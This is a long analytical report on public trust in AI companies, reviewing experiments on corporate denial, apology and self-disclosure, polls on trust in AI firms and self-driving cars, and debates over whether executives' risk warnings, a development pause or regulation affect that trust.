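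Some of these connections are thin. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, was a director from 2024 to 2025 at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's fund. That fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley took the job. Wang also notes that Hedley's colleague Steven Adler gave money to a political committee that Anthropic supports indirectly, but donating to the committee does not mean that Adler received Anthropic's money. Neither connection shows that 1,300 employees signed something they did not believe.

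The stronger part of Wang's case concerns Anthropic itself. The company is the main funder of Public First, a political group that provides most of that committee's money. Anthropic is also the largest or second-largest source of campaign contributions to two members of Congress who introduced AI bills on 23 July, two days after the Hugging Face break-in was disclosed. The break-in was reason enough for a bill, so the timing proves little. But a company that spends money on the politics of its own regulation should expect people to examine what it asks for, just as they examine Leading the Future.

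In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) repeats a report that Coxon received a scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022 from a foundation that supports effective altruism, before he worked at any lab. Goertzel, an AI researcher who rejects the movement's views on risk, concedes that the exact sum is "online gossip" and that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. Goertzel objects that the press presented Coxon as a programmer who became alarmed by his work, when Coxon was probably already alarmed before he started.

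If that is right, the resignation is weaker evidence that something inside the labs would frighten someone with no prior opinion. It also makes the advertising theory less plausible in Coxon's case. According to Goertzel, Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest and used the publicity to accuse the company of recklessness weeks before it asked the public to invest.

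## What do experiments show about the effect of such messages?

Jacob Coxon's resignation posts reached a huge audience, but nobody knows how many readers changed their minds. Measuring that requires randomised experiments, like those Hoes and Gilardi ran with headlines about extinction. Much of the other evidence comes from older research on how people react when someone accused of wrongdoing denies it, apologises for it or reveals it first. A few experiments have tested messages about AI, but hardly any have tested an AI company's statements about itself.

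### Denial and apology

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a tax accountant. Each student watched a job interview in which the recruiter brought up a rumour that the applicant had understated a client's income on a tax return. In one version, she had done so because she didn't know the tax rules well enough (a failure of competence). In the other, she had done it on purpose (a failure of integrity). She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics at her old firm.

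When the rumour was about dishonesty, students thought her more honest if she denied it than if she apologised, and they were more willing to hire her and give her responsibility. When it was about incompetence, an apology generally worked better. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that people learn little about someone's ability from one mistake, since anyone can make one, but assume that only a dishonest person would cheat even once. Apologising for a mistake therefore does little harm to a person's reputation, but apologising for cheating convinces people that the person is dishonest.

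In a second experiment, 444 students also learned whether an official investigation had found the applicant guilty or innocent. On average, they trusted a guilty applicant more if she had apologised and an innocent one more if she had denied the accusation. But if she had cheated on purpose, they rated her almost as highly after a false denial as after an apology on most measures, including honesty.

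The tax return was equally wrong in every version of the interview, and only the explanation changed. This gives an accused company a reason to call a deliberate decision a mistake and then apologise for the mistake.

People may judge a company differently from a job applicant. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) therefore had 282 students at Lund University read newspaper articles accusing a fictional Swedish energy company of bribing foreign officials. The evidence was weak for some students, while for others it included hidden-camera footage of an official taking a bribe from a company executive. The company then either apologised or dismissed the accusations as "groundless", and the students rated the company on scales from 1 to 7.

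| Average rating | Weak evidence, apology | Weak evidence, denial | Strong evidence, apology | Strong evidence, denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 2.44 | 3.59 | 2.43 | 3.16 |
| Concern for others | 2.91 | 3.22 | 2.79 | 3.11 |
| Ability | 3.19 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| Willingness to trust it | 2.42 | 3.14 | 2.46 | 2.61 |

When the evidence was strong, denial still produced higher ratings than an apology for integrity and concern for others, although the researchers had expected the apology to do better. The other two differences were small enough to be due to chance.

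But denial did not make the company look honest, since its integrity ratings were below the midpoint of the scale in all four groups. Students also gave the strong evidence an average of only 4.84 out of 7, so many of them still had room for doubt. Fuoli and colleagues add that Swedes are unusually trusting and see little corruption at home, and that the study measured only immediate reactions. A company that denies a bribe and later loses in court might end up with less trust than one that confessed.

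Most earlier experiments with companies found that apologies worked better, but these experiments usually involved accidents such as plane crashes and faulty products. People may see these as failures of competence, in which case the results fit those of Kim and colleagues. If the same pattern holds for AI, a lab that released a faulty model would do better to apologise. A lab accused of hiding what it knew could benefit in the short term from denying the accusation, even though this is when the public would most need the truth.

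This research is only indirect evidence about dismissals of risk. An investigator could find out whether the applicant falsified the return, but a company that calls a danger remote is making a forecast, and its audience may not learn for years whether it was right.

### Disclosing bad news first

A company often knows about a problem first, so it can announce the problem before a journalist or regulator discovers it. Researchers call this "stealing thunder", a term from studies of mock trials in which defendants revealed damaging evidence before the prosecution could.

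Fennis and Stroebe (2013), in *Softening the Blow*, had 65 undergraduates at a Dutch university read that a cholesterol drug from an invented company could cause headaches. Some read that the company had called a press conference to announce this, and others that an outside agency had discovered it. The students could then order a free health-check CD-ROM from the company. Of those who read that the company had announced the side effect itself, 59 percent ordered one, compared with 13 percent of the others.

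The experiment was so small that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 66 percentage points, and ordering a free disc requires little trust. In two further experiments, each with just over 70 people, Fennis and Stroebe found that volunteering bad news helped only companies that already had a poor reputation. They suggest that people don't expect such a company to do this, so its candour makes more of an impression.

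The benefit looks less dependable in later studies. In *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure*, with 180 Dutch participants, companies that came forward kept more trust if they had done something immoral, but gained no advantage if their product was harmful. The second result conflicts with the headache experiment, which was about a product's side effect. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) reports that coming forward worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. In a Korean study, *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (2021), some people distrusted such announcements because they were cynical about corporations, and the company's later actions also mattered.

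These experiments compare a company that confesses with one that gets caught, but a real company may also hope that nobody will find out. Suppose 70 percent of students (an invented figure) would have ordered the CD-ROM if they had never heard about the headaches. If the chance of exposure is *q*, the average order rate for a company that stays silent is 70(1 − *q*) + 13*q* percent. This is higher than the 59 percent for confessing whenever *q* is below about 19 percent. A company that expects to keep its secret could therefore still prefer silence, unless the law requires disclosure and punishes concealment.

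### Claims that don't match the record

Experiments on greenwashing test what happens when people can compare a company's claims with its conduct. In 2014 the marketing researchers Gergely Nyilasy, Harsha Gangadharbatla and Angela Paladino told people that a company's environmental record was either good or bad. Participants also saw an advertisement about the company's environmental virtues, a general corporate advertisement, or no advertisement. A bad record hurt people's opinion of the brand more if the company had advertised its environmental virtues. Even when the record was good, people had a lower opinion of the brand after seeing either advertisement than after seeing none.

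Menno de Jong and colleagues found a more mixed result in 2018. Greenwashing somewhat improved people's view of a company's environmental performance, but it damaged their view of its integrity and did not make them more interested in buying its products.

An AI lab that exaggerates its safety work might face the same reaction, but only if people notice. In these experiments, the researchers gave participants both the claim and the facts that contradicted it, but few people will check whether a lab followed its own safety policy.

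### How long the effects last

Participants in most of these experiments read one message and answered questions a few minutes later. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested conditions closer to a real debate. In experiments they published in 2007, opposing frames tended to cancel out when people heard strong arguments from both sides. In experiments they published in 2010, the competing messages arrived days or weeks apart, on subjects such as the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law. The effect of the first message had usually faded by the time the second arrived, so the latest message had the most influence.

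Participants in those experiments had to read whatever the researchers gave them. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, instead let people choose some of their own information about health care policy. The first frame people saw then had a lasting influence, because they looked for material that agreed with it and rejected later arguments against it.

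A company's first answer to a new question may have the most influence on people who go on to read about the subject, while the company would have to keep repeating its answer to people who encounter the subject only occasionally. Researchers have mostly measured the effects of AI messages right after a single exposure, and these effects may shrink within weeks or last much longer, depending on what people read next.

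### Good and bad news about AI

Companies often answer questions about job losses by talking about productivity. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of information about each topic on 1,995 managers in the United States and Britain in November 2025. Each manager watched one of three videos of about two minutes. One summarised research on AI's productivity benefits, another covered research on its potential to replace workers, and a control video gave general facts about AI companies.

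The video about job losses lowered managers' intentions to adopt AI or recommend it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the managers who watched it were less keen on AI than the average manager in the control group. The video also made managers more cautious about staffing, by 0.2 standard deviations, so they planned to hold back on both AI and staffing rather than replace staff with AI.

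The productivity video had no significant average effect, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. A likely reason is that more than 70 percent of the managers already felt positive about AI before watching. The video did make managers who were less familiar with AI more willing to recommend it. The managers were stating intentions, which may not predict what they do once their own bosses tell them to use AI.

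Good news had more effect in Brodeur, Cook and Valenta's *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a text about AI's environmental benefits, a text about its energy use and emissions, or neither. Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and the control group's average was 8.5. The table shows how the other groups differed from the control group.

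| What people rated | After the positive text | After the negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Intention to use AI in future | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |
| Willingness to buy a premium chatbot subscription | +8.0 | −4.1 (not significant) |

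The texts changed people's beliefs much more than their views on regulation. The 5.4-point rise in support for stricter rules is also uncertain, because it would narrowly miss statistical significance under the more common two-sided test.

The subscription result is relevant to companies that answer a question about harm by citing a benefit. The positive text was mainly about AI that saves energy in buildings, which is not something a chatbot subscription does. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people group different technologies together as "AI". If so, a company could improve its chatbot's image by citing the benefits of another company's unrelated AI product. However, the researchers measured many outcomes, so another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on this one.

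Good news may have worked better in the environmental study because it was newer to the audience. Many of the Americans in that study had probably not heard that AI can save energy, while most of the managers had already heard that it saves time.

### Which warnings persuade people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared warnings about different kinds of risk to find out which would get the public to press for regulation. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three each about children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

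Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons came in the middle, and those about existential risk did worst overall. In the detailed results, existential risk came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups, although Trippenbach and colleagues state in their summary that it came last in every demographic group. One unpopular message about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for mental health, so the ranking depends partly on how the researchers worded each message.

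This method can show only which messages people prefer to others. Even if all 18 were very persuasive, one would come last. The study also had no control group, and choosing a message in a survey is much easier than writing to a politician. In the team's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their worries with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the study supports the claim that warnings about jobs are more compelling than warnings about extinction, but not the claim that they would mobilise anyone.

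Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some support for this. Engagious held two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reaction from moment to moment as they listen to a message.

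In July, Engagious told participants that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. The account persuaded both liberals and conservatives, and it horrified many of them. Participants in both rounds supported specific safety rules, and in July they did so whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

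Engagious also tested an optimistic script of the kind the industry might use. Participants did not believe its claims about huge improvements in health, longevity, food production and the economy. They doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

These results are suggestive at best. The groups were small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear different scripts. It ran the groups to develop messages in favour of safety rules, so it had little reason to make the opposing script as persuasive as possible. Engagious also changed other parts of the safety script between July and August. For example, it dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber and added an acknowledgement that the risks sound like science fiction. The break-in may explain most of the better reception, but we cannot separate its effect from that of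 the other changes.

The poor reception of the optimistic script is consistent with the environmental experiment, because Brodeur and colleagues described a fairly modest benefit, whereas the script promised near-miracles. People may be more likely to believe a lab's reassurances if it makes small claims that it can support.

### Testing a company's own statements

In the experiment on AI and the environment, it made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message, but neither was selling AI. The speaker may matter more when they run an AI company, since conservatives in the focus groups were unmoved by the executives' warnings. A proper test would vary what a company says about its own product and measure trust in the company.

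Very few experiments have tested the effect of AI developers dismissing or reframing safety and ethics concerns. One of the closest is by Sera Choi, a doctoral student at Colorado State University, described in PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis*. Choi invented a company whose AI recruiting tool favoured men, and tested a denial, an apology and an excuse as responses. PR Daily reports that two of the three worked fairly well. But in this scenario the tool's bias had already come to light, so the experiment tested ways to repair trust after a failure, not the effect of dismissing a risk in advance.

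Other researchers have studied apologies by the AI systems themselves. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared apologies that chatbots gave for errors, invented facts and biased answers. They generally preferred apologies that explained what had gone wrong, though this varied with the person and the kind of mistake. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of similar research, describes conflicting results. In one study an explanation reduced distrust, while in another it restored less trust than a promise to improve. These findings may not apply to statements by developers, since a user may forgive a chatbot for a wrong answer and still distrust the company that released it.

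To fill the gap, researchers could show everyone the same news story about a risk, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice to a teenager, and then randomly assign four versions of the company's response:

- no comment
- a dismissal, such as "this is extremely rare"
- an average benefit, such as "most teenagers tell us it helps them"
- an admission that the problem is real, with a specific plan to fix it

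Participants would rate the company's competence and honesty separately, because the older research suggests that a statement can affect the two ratings differently. They would also say how worried they are about the risk and whether they support regulation. A company's reply might make people less worried without increasing their trust in the company, and a single question about attitudes would not show the difference.

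Half of the participants in each group would then read that an independent investigation had found that the harm was common, and the other half would read that it was very rare. This would show whether people trust a company less after a false reassurance and more after a true one. If trust depended only on how confident the company had sounded, companies would have little incentive to be accurate.

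The experiment would need to be fairly large. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two groups takes about 16/*d*<sup>2</sup> people in each, where *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. For a difference of 0.2, that means 400 people for each of the four responses, or 1,600 in total. Testing whether the investigation changes the effect of a response by 0.2 standard deviations would take about 800 people in each of eight groups, or 6,400 in total. This is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that.

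Researchers should question the same people again a few weeks later, after some of them have read a critic's reply. They should also use both an invented company and a real one, because people already have an opinion of OpenAI or Meta but not of an invented company.

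## Do people trust these companies, and does talking about risk change that?

Polls suggest that most Americans have little trust in companies that use or develop AI, but whether that trust is falling depends on the poll question. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 percent of adults trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share fell from 30 to 20 percent. Overall trust had risen gradually over the previous two years and is still somewhat higher than in 2023 or 2024.

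Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) shows no overall change in trust between August 2024 and February 2026. In both months, 59 percent of Americans had "not too much" or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew has no figure for 2025, so it would have missed a rise followed by a fall. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank, whereas Pew asked about developing AI as well as using it.

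Pew's overall figure held steady because Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share with little or no confidence fell from 60 to 53 percent among Republicans and rose from 59 to 65 percent among Democrats. Axios (2026) describes a similar change in the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks well-known companies by reputation. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The president's party changed in between, so politics probably explains some of the movement.

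Some polls about "trust in AI" don't measure trust in companies. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked how often people can trust information generated by AI, which is mainly a question about accuracy. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), by contrast, used data from the polling firm Morning Consult, which asks whether people trust a brand to do the right thing.

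| Survey | What it measured | Sample | Latest result | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | US adults | 27% | 31% in 2025 |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 5,119 adults | 59% | 59% in August 2024 |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Can trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time | 1,397 adults | 21% | Largely unchanged since April 2025 |
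| Laughlin, April 2026 | Share who trust an AI brand minus share who distrust it, average of ten brands | 700 to 5,000 a month per brand | +8.5 points | About +12 in October 2025 |

In August 2026 a CNBC poll asked Americans aged 18 to 34 which chief executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman came second with 31 percent, followed by Elon Musk with 30 and Mark Zuckerberg with 29. Dario Amodei, who is known for warning about AI's risks, had 24 percent.

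Amodei's low rating might mean that his warnings made people trust him less, or only that fewer people know him. In Morning Consult's data for March and April, 73 percent of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic, compared with 44 percent for OpenAI. More people trusted OpenAI (32 percent) than Anthropic (17 percent). But among people who had an opinion of the company, about 65 percent trusted Anthropic and 58 percent trusted OpenAI.

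### Self-driving cars and social media

In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, 13 percent of Americans said they would trust a self-driving car, and six in ten said they would be afraid to ride in one. Trust was up from 9 percent a year earlier, but Kelley Blue Book notes that the survey covered only 888 people and that trust had been 15 percent in 2022. A four-point rise is close to what chance could produce in samples of that size. In a February 2026 survey, 71 percent said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 5 percent said they ever ride in one (Pew Research Center, 2026).

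*Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) surveyed about 2,000 people a year. Drivers became less likely to trust fully self-driving technology to prevent crashes and less comfortable with the idea of robotaxis, even as Waymo built up good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. But trust rose in systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed but need the driver to stay in charge.

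Figures for social media companies are harder to compare. In May 2026, Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults whom they trusted to use AI responsibly. Net trust (the share who said a group could be trusted minus the share who said it could not) was −14 points for AI companies, −23 for social media platforms and −28 for the federal government. General distrust is similar for AI and social media companies. On average, 25.5 percent of people who know an AI brand distrust it, compared with 25.4 percent for social media brands and 32.2 percent for tobacco brands.

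Stewart and Tanner (2026) argue in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* that young people's distrust of AI continues a decade of falling confidence in technology and social media firms. They say AI companies inherited much of this distrust from companies like Meta, some of which now develop AI themselves.

### Do warnings frighten people away?

Some commentators blame AI executives for talking too much about danger. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that Amodei makes people think of AI as unsafe whenever he says his company puts safety first. Gioino writes that airlines learned to avoid this. By the 1930s, according to the historian Richard Popp, they kept mountains, night flights, open water and maintenance work out of their advertisements because these might remind people of crashes.

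Pan Am broke the taboo on advertising safety in the 1980s, when it promoted its security during a wave of hijacking and bomb threats. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn said the bombing finally convinced the airline industry to stop using the word "safe".

This history shows what airlines believed about their customers, but not whether the word "safety" frightened anyone. Pan Am's campaign looks bad mainly because the reassurance proved false. Airlines can also leave safety out of their advertisements because governments license pilots, inspect aircraft and investigate crashes. AI labs have no comparable outside checks, so if they stopped talking about risk, the public would lose one of its few sources of information.

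Gioino also cites an Anthropic television advertisement that opened on a burning house, showed rows of tombstones and included the question of whether AI can be trusted. Altman, who runs a competing company, wrote that he had thought it was satire, but his reaction isn't evidence of what ordinary viewers thought.

Others in the industry and the White House share the complaint. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public" (Axios, *AI CEOs are scaring America*). Zuckerberg found it "surprising that the discourse from many developing AI is so filled with doom" (Wilkins, 2026, *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*).

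Amodei answered such criticism in August 2026 by blaming a distrust of companies and governments that goes back decades, Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He argued that an advertisement claiming AI will cure cancer would look deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". He also claimed that honesty about risk is no worse for public trust than ignoring it, and may be better.

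Amodei was defending his own conduct, and his explanation only partly fits the polls. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 57 percent of Americans expected AI to be good for medical research and 16 percent expected it to be bad. It was the only one of 13 areas in which optimists outnumbered pessimists. Sixty-nine percent expected a negative effect on privacy, and 58 percent expected one on jobs. A cure for cancer would confirm what many people already expect, but it would not address their other worries.

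Morning Consult's May survey gives his claim about honesty some indirect support. In it, 33 percent agreed that AI companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks", while 13 percent agreed that the companies are upfront about limitations and risks. People who already think companies hide problems may not find silence reassuring, but the survey did not test how they would react if companies were more candid.

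### Jobs, data centres and accidents

Fear of unemployment is another possible cause. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71 percent of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. *Youth poll* (Axios, 2026) reports that 27 percent of 18- to 34-year-olds surveyed believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, although research suggests that such losses are rarer. This fear is hard to separate from the executives' warnings, because Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

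Data centres have also become unpopular. Annenberg researchers ran surveys in February–March and June–July 2026, and interviewed 1,241 people both times. Between the two full surveys, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42 to 40 percent, a change small enough to be chance. So at least over those months, opposition to data centres grew without people becoming more pessimistic about AI in general.

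Accidents can change public opinion quickly. Automotive Fleet reported that the share of American drivers who would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in 2018, after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg that March. The break-in at Hugging Face may have had a similar effect on trust in AI labs, but Pew's and Annenberg's latest surveys ended before OpenAI disclosed it.

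### What timing and other countries suggest

Polls repeated over time cannot separate these causes, because several of them changed at once. If trust falls by four points in a year, warnings may have lowered it by four, or layoffs may have lowered it by six while candid warnings raised it by two.

Timing can still make some explanations less likely. In McClain and Park's figures, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. The heads of the main labs signed the extinction statement in 2023, but millions of people also first tried ChatGPT then. The share has since stayed between 50 and 52 percent, although executives have continued to issue warnings.

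Between 2024 and 2026, concern about AI rose from 39 to 55 percent among adults under 30 but fell from 56 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64. Warnings about AI risk would not by themselves explain why concern rose only in the younger group. Jobs are a more natural explanation, since younger adults are just starting their careers and the share of them who expect AI to reduce employment rose from 61 to 73 percent. However, they may also see more alarming clips on social media.

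Laughlin compares trust in ChatGPT across 28 countries, again by subtracting distrust from trust. The score averages about 10 points in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, roughly 30 points below the average elsewhere. In the year to April 2026, it fell by 1.4 points in the United States, 3.1 in Canada and 6.5 in Australia, and rose by 4.7 in France and 11 in Indonesia.

American executives' warnings probably reach English speakers most easily, so this pattern is roughly consistent with the warnings harming trust. But trust rose by 4.6 points in Britain, where politicians had talked about extinction at least as openly. Countries also differ in how fast their economies are growing and in how much their people trust companies generally.

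Differences between companies give little evidence that a company loses trust by warning about its product. Over the same year, Americans' net trust rose by 1.4 points for Anthropic and 6 for Gemini, and fell by 2.2 for OpenAI and 5 for Meta AI. Anthropic's change is too small to mean much, and most people had no opinion of the company. Its warnings could also have damaged the whole industry's reputation without hurting its own. Existing experiments on warnings have mostly measured worry, so to find out, researchers would need to show the warnings to randomly chosen people and then ask about trust.

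### Would a pause make people trust the labs more?

For *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies corporate behaviour, surveyed 1,000 American adults online on 18 August. It found that 72 percent supported pausing or slowing AI development so that developers could evaluate each model more carefully. Fifty-one percent said a pause would increase their trust in AI companies, but only 18 percent said it would do so "a lot".

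The result shows that the idea is popular, but it is weak evidence of how a pause would affect trust. People are often bad at predicting their own reactions. Teenagers had blamed Instagram's like counts for their anxiety, but hiding the counts did not help. The survey also gave the pause an attractive purpose, while a real one would come with arguments about who was cheating, whether China would catch up and whether the labs wanted to protect their lead. In the same survey, 40 percent said it would be a major problem if the United States lost its technological or military dominance during a pause.

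Some people may also have answered to show approval of a pause more than to predict how it would affect their trust. Among people who opposed a pause, 31 percent still said it would increase their trust in AI companies. Just Capital did not use a random sample, so its results may not represent the country. It also sells companies data about public expectations.

A better test would be to tell a random half of participants about a real case in which a lab delayed a model for safety reasons, then ask all participants how much they trust that lab. Comparing polls from before and after the executives' call for a slowdown in September 2026 would be less informative, because the campaign against AI safety began the same week.

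### Trust and support for regulation

Companies might want public trust partly because they expect it to reduce demand for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined that link in a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. The survey measured trust in AI companies with three questions, including whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits. It also measured support for slowing AI development on a seven-point scale.

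People who trusted the companies more were less supportive of slowing down AI. Each additional standard deviation of trust went with 0.27 standard deviations less support, after controlling for demographics and for trust in government and in AI itself. The figure fell to 0.14, or about a fifth of a point on the scale, after also controlling for how dangerous people thought AI was. Perceived danger had a much stronger link to support, and each additional standard deviation of it went with about three-quarters of a point more.

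Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation, but people who saw AI as risky were again more supportive of regulation. The results may differ because the questions were different. Someone who trusts OpenAI can agree that AI needs some rules and still oppose slowing it down.

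Neither study shows what causes what. Trusting a company may make its product seem safer, or people who think the product is safe may see no reason to distrust the company. But if perceived danger does drive support for regulation, a company that persuades people a risk is remote could weaken that support even if it gained no trust.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between invented regulatory proposals. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Giving authority to governments instead of companies made a difference of only about three points. That small difference is understandable in the United States, where 74 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, but 67 percent in a Pew survey had little or no confidence in its ability to do so effectively.

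### Using AI without trusting the companies

Trust in AI companies is low, but more people are using their products. In Pew surveys reported by Gottfried and colleagues, the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, though the wording of the question changed. AP-NORC (2026) found that daily use had risen from 6 to 11 percent since 2024, while 52 percent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good to society. In Annenberg's survey, however, the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22 to 16 percent between early spring and summer 2026.

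Using a chatbot requires much less trust than approving of the company behind it. A person who asks for a recipe can judge the result by cooking it, but cannot check what the company does with their data or how carefully it tests its next model. Refusing to use AI also does little to protect anyone from its effects on society. An office worker who fears that AI will take her job may have more reason to learn how to use it because of that fear.

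Using AI may also improve people's opinion of the product without improving their opinion of the company that makes it. AP-NORC found that confidence in AI-generated information had grown. In Just Capital's survey, 78 percent of daily users supported pausing or slowing development, a larger share than in the public as a whole. Growing sales therefore do not show that customers think the companies behave responsibly.

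### Would more trust be deserved?

Higher trust is desirable only if the companies are trustworthy, and that varies by industry. Waymo probably deserves more trust than people express in polls, at least on ordinary streets in cities where it already operates. But the polls are about self-driving cars in general. If trust in all of them rose, companies that do not publish their mileage would benefit from Waymo's record.

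Meta gave Congress and parents an incomplete account of its research on teenagers, so people have good reason to doubt its reassurances. Its settlement with the states gives an independent auditor access to its records. Favourable findings from the auditor would give people a better reason to trust Meta than its own statements could.

Outsiders have less information about AI, including at companies that only use it. Just Capital looked for public information on nine AI topics at 1,002 large American companies and found none on any topic at 498. Only 10 percent of the companies had published a policy on preventing harm from AI, even by Just Capital's broad criteria.

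Candour about risk can also give people reason to trust a company more in one way and less in another. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline. Someone who believes this has reason to trust Anthropic's honesty more and its control over its models less, and may not know how to answer a pollster who asks only whether they trust the company.
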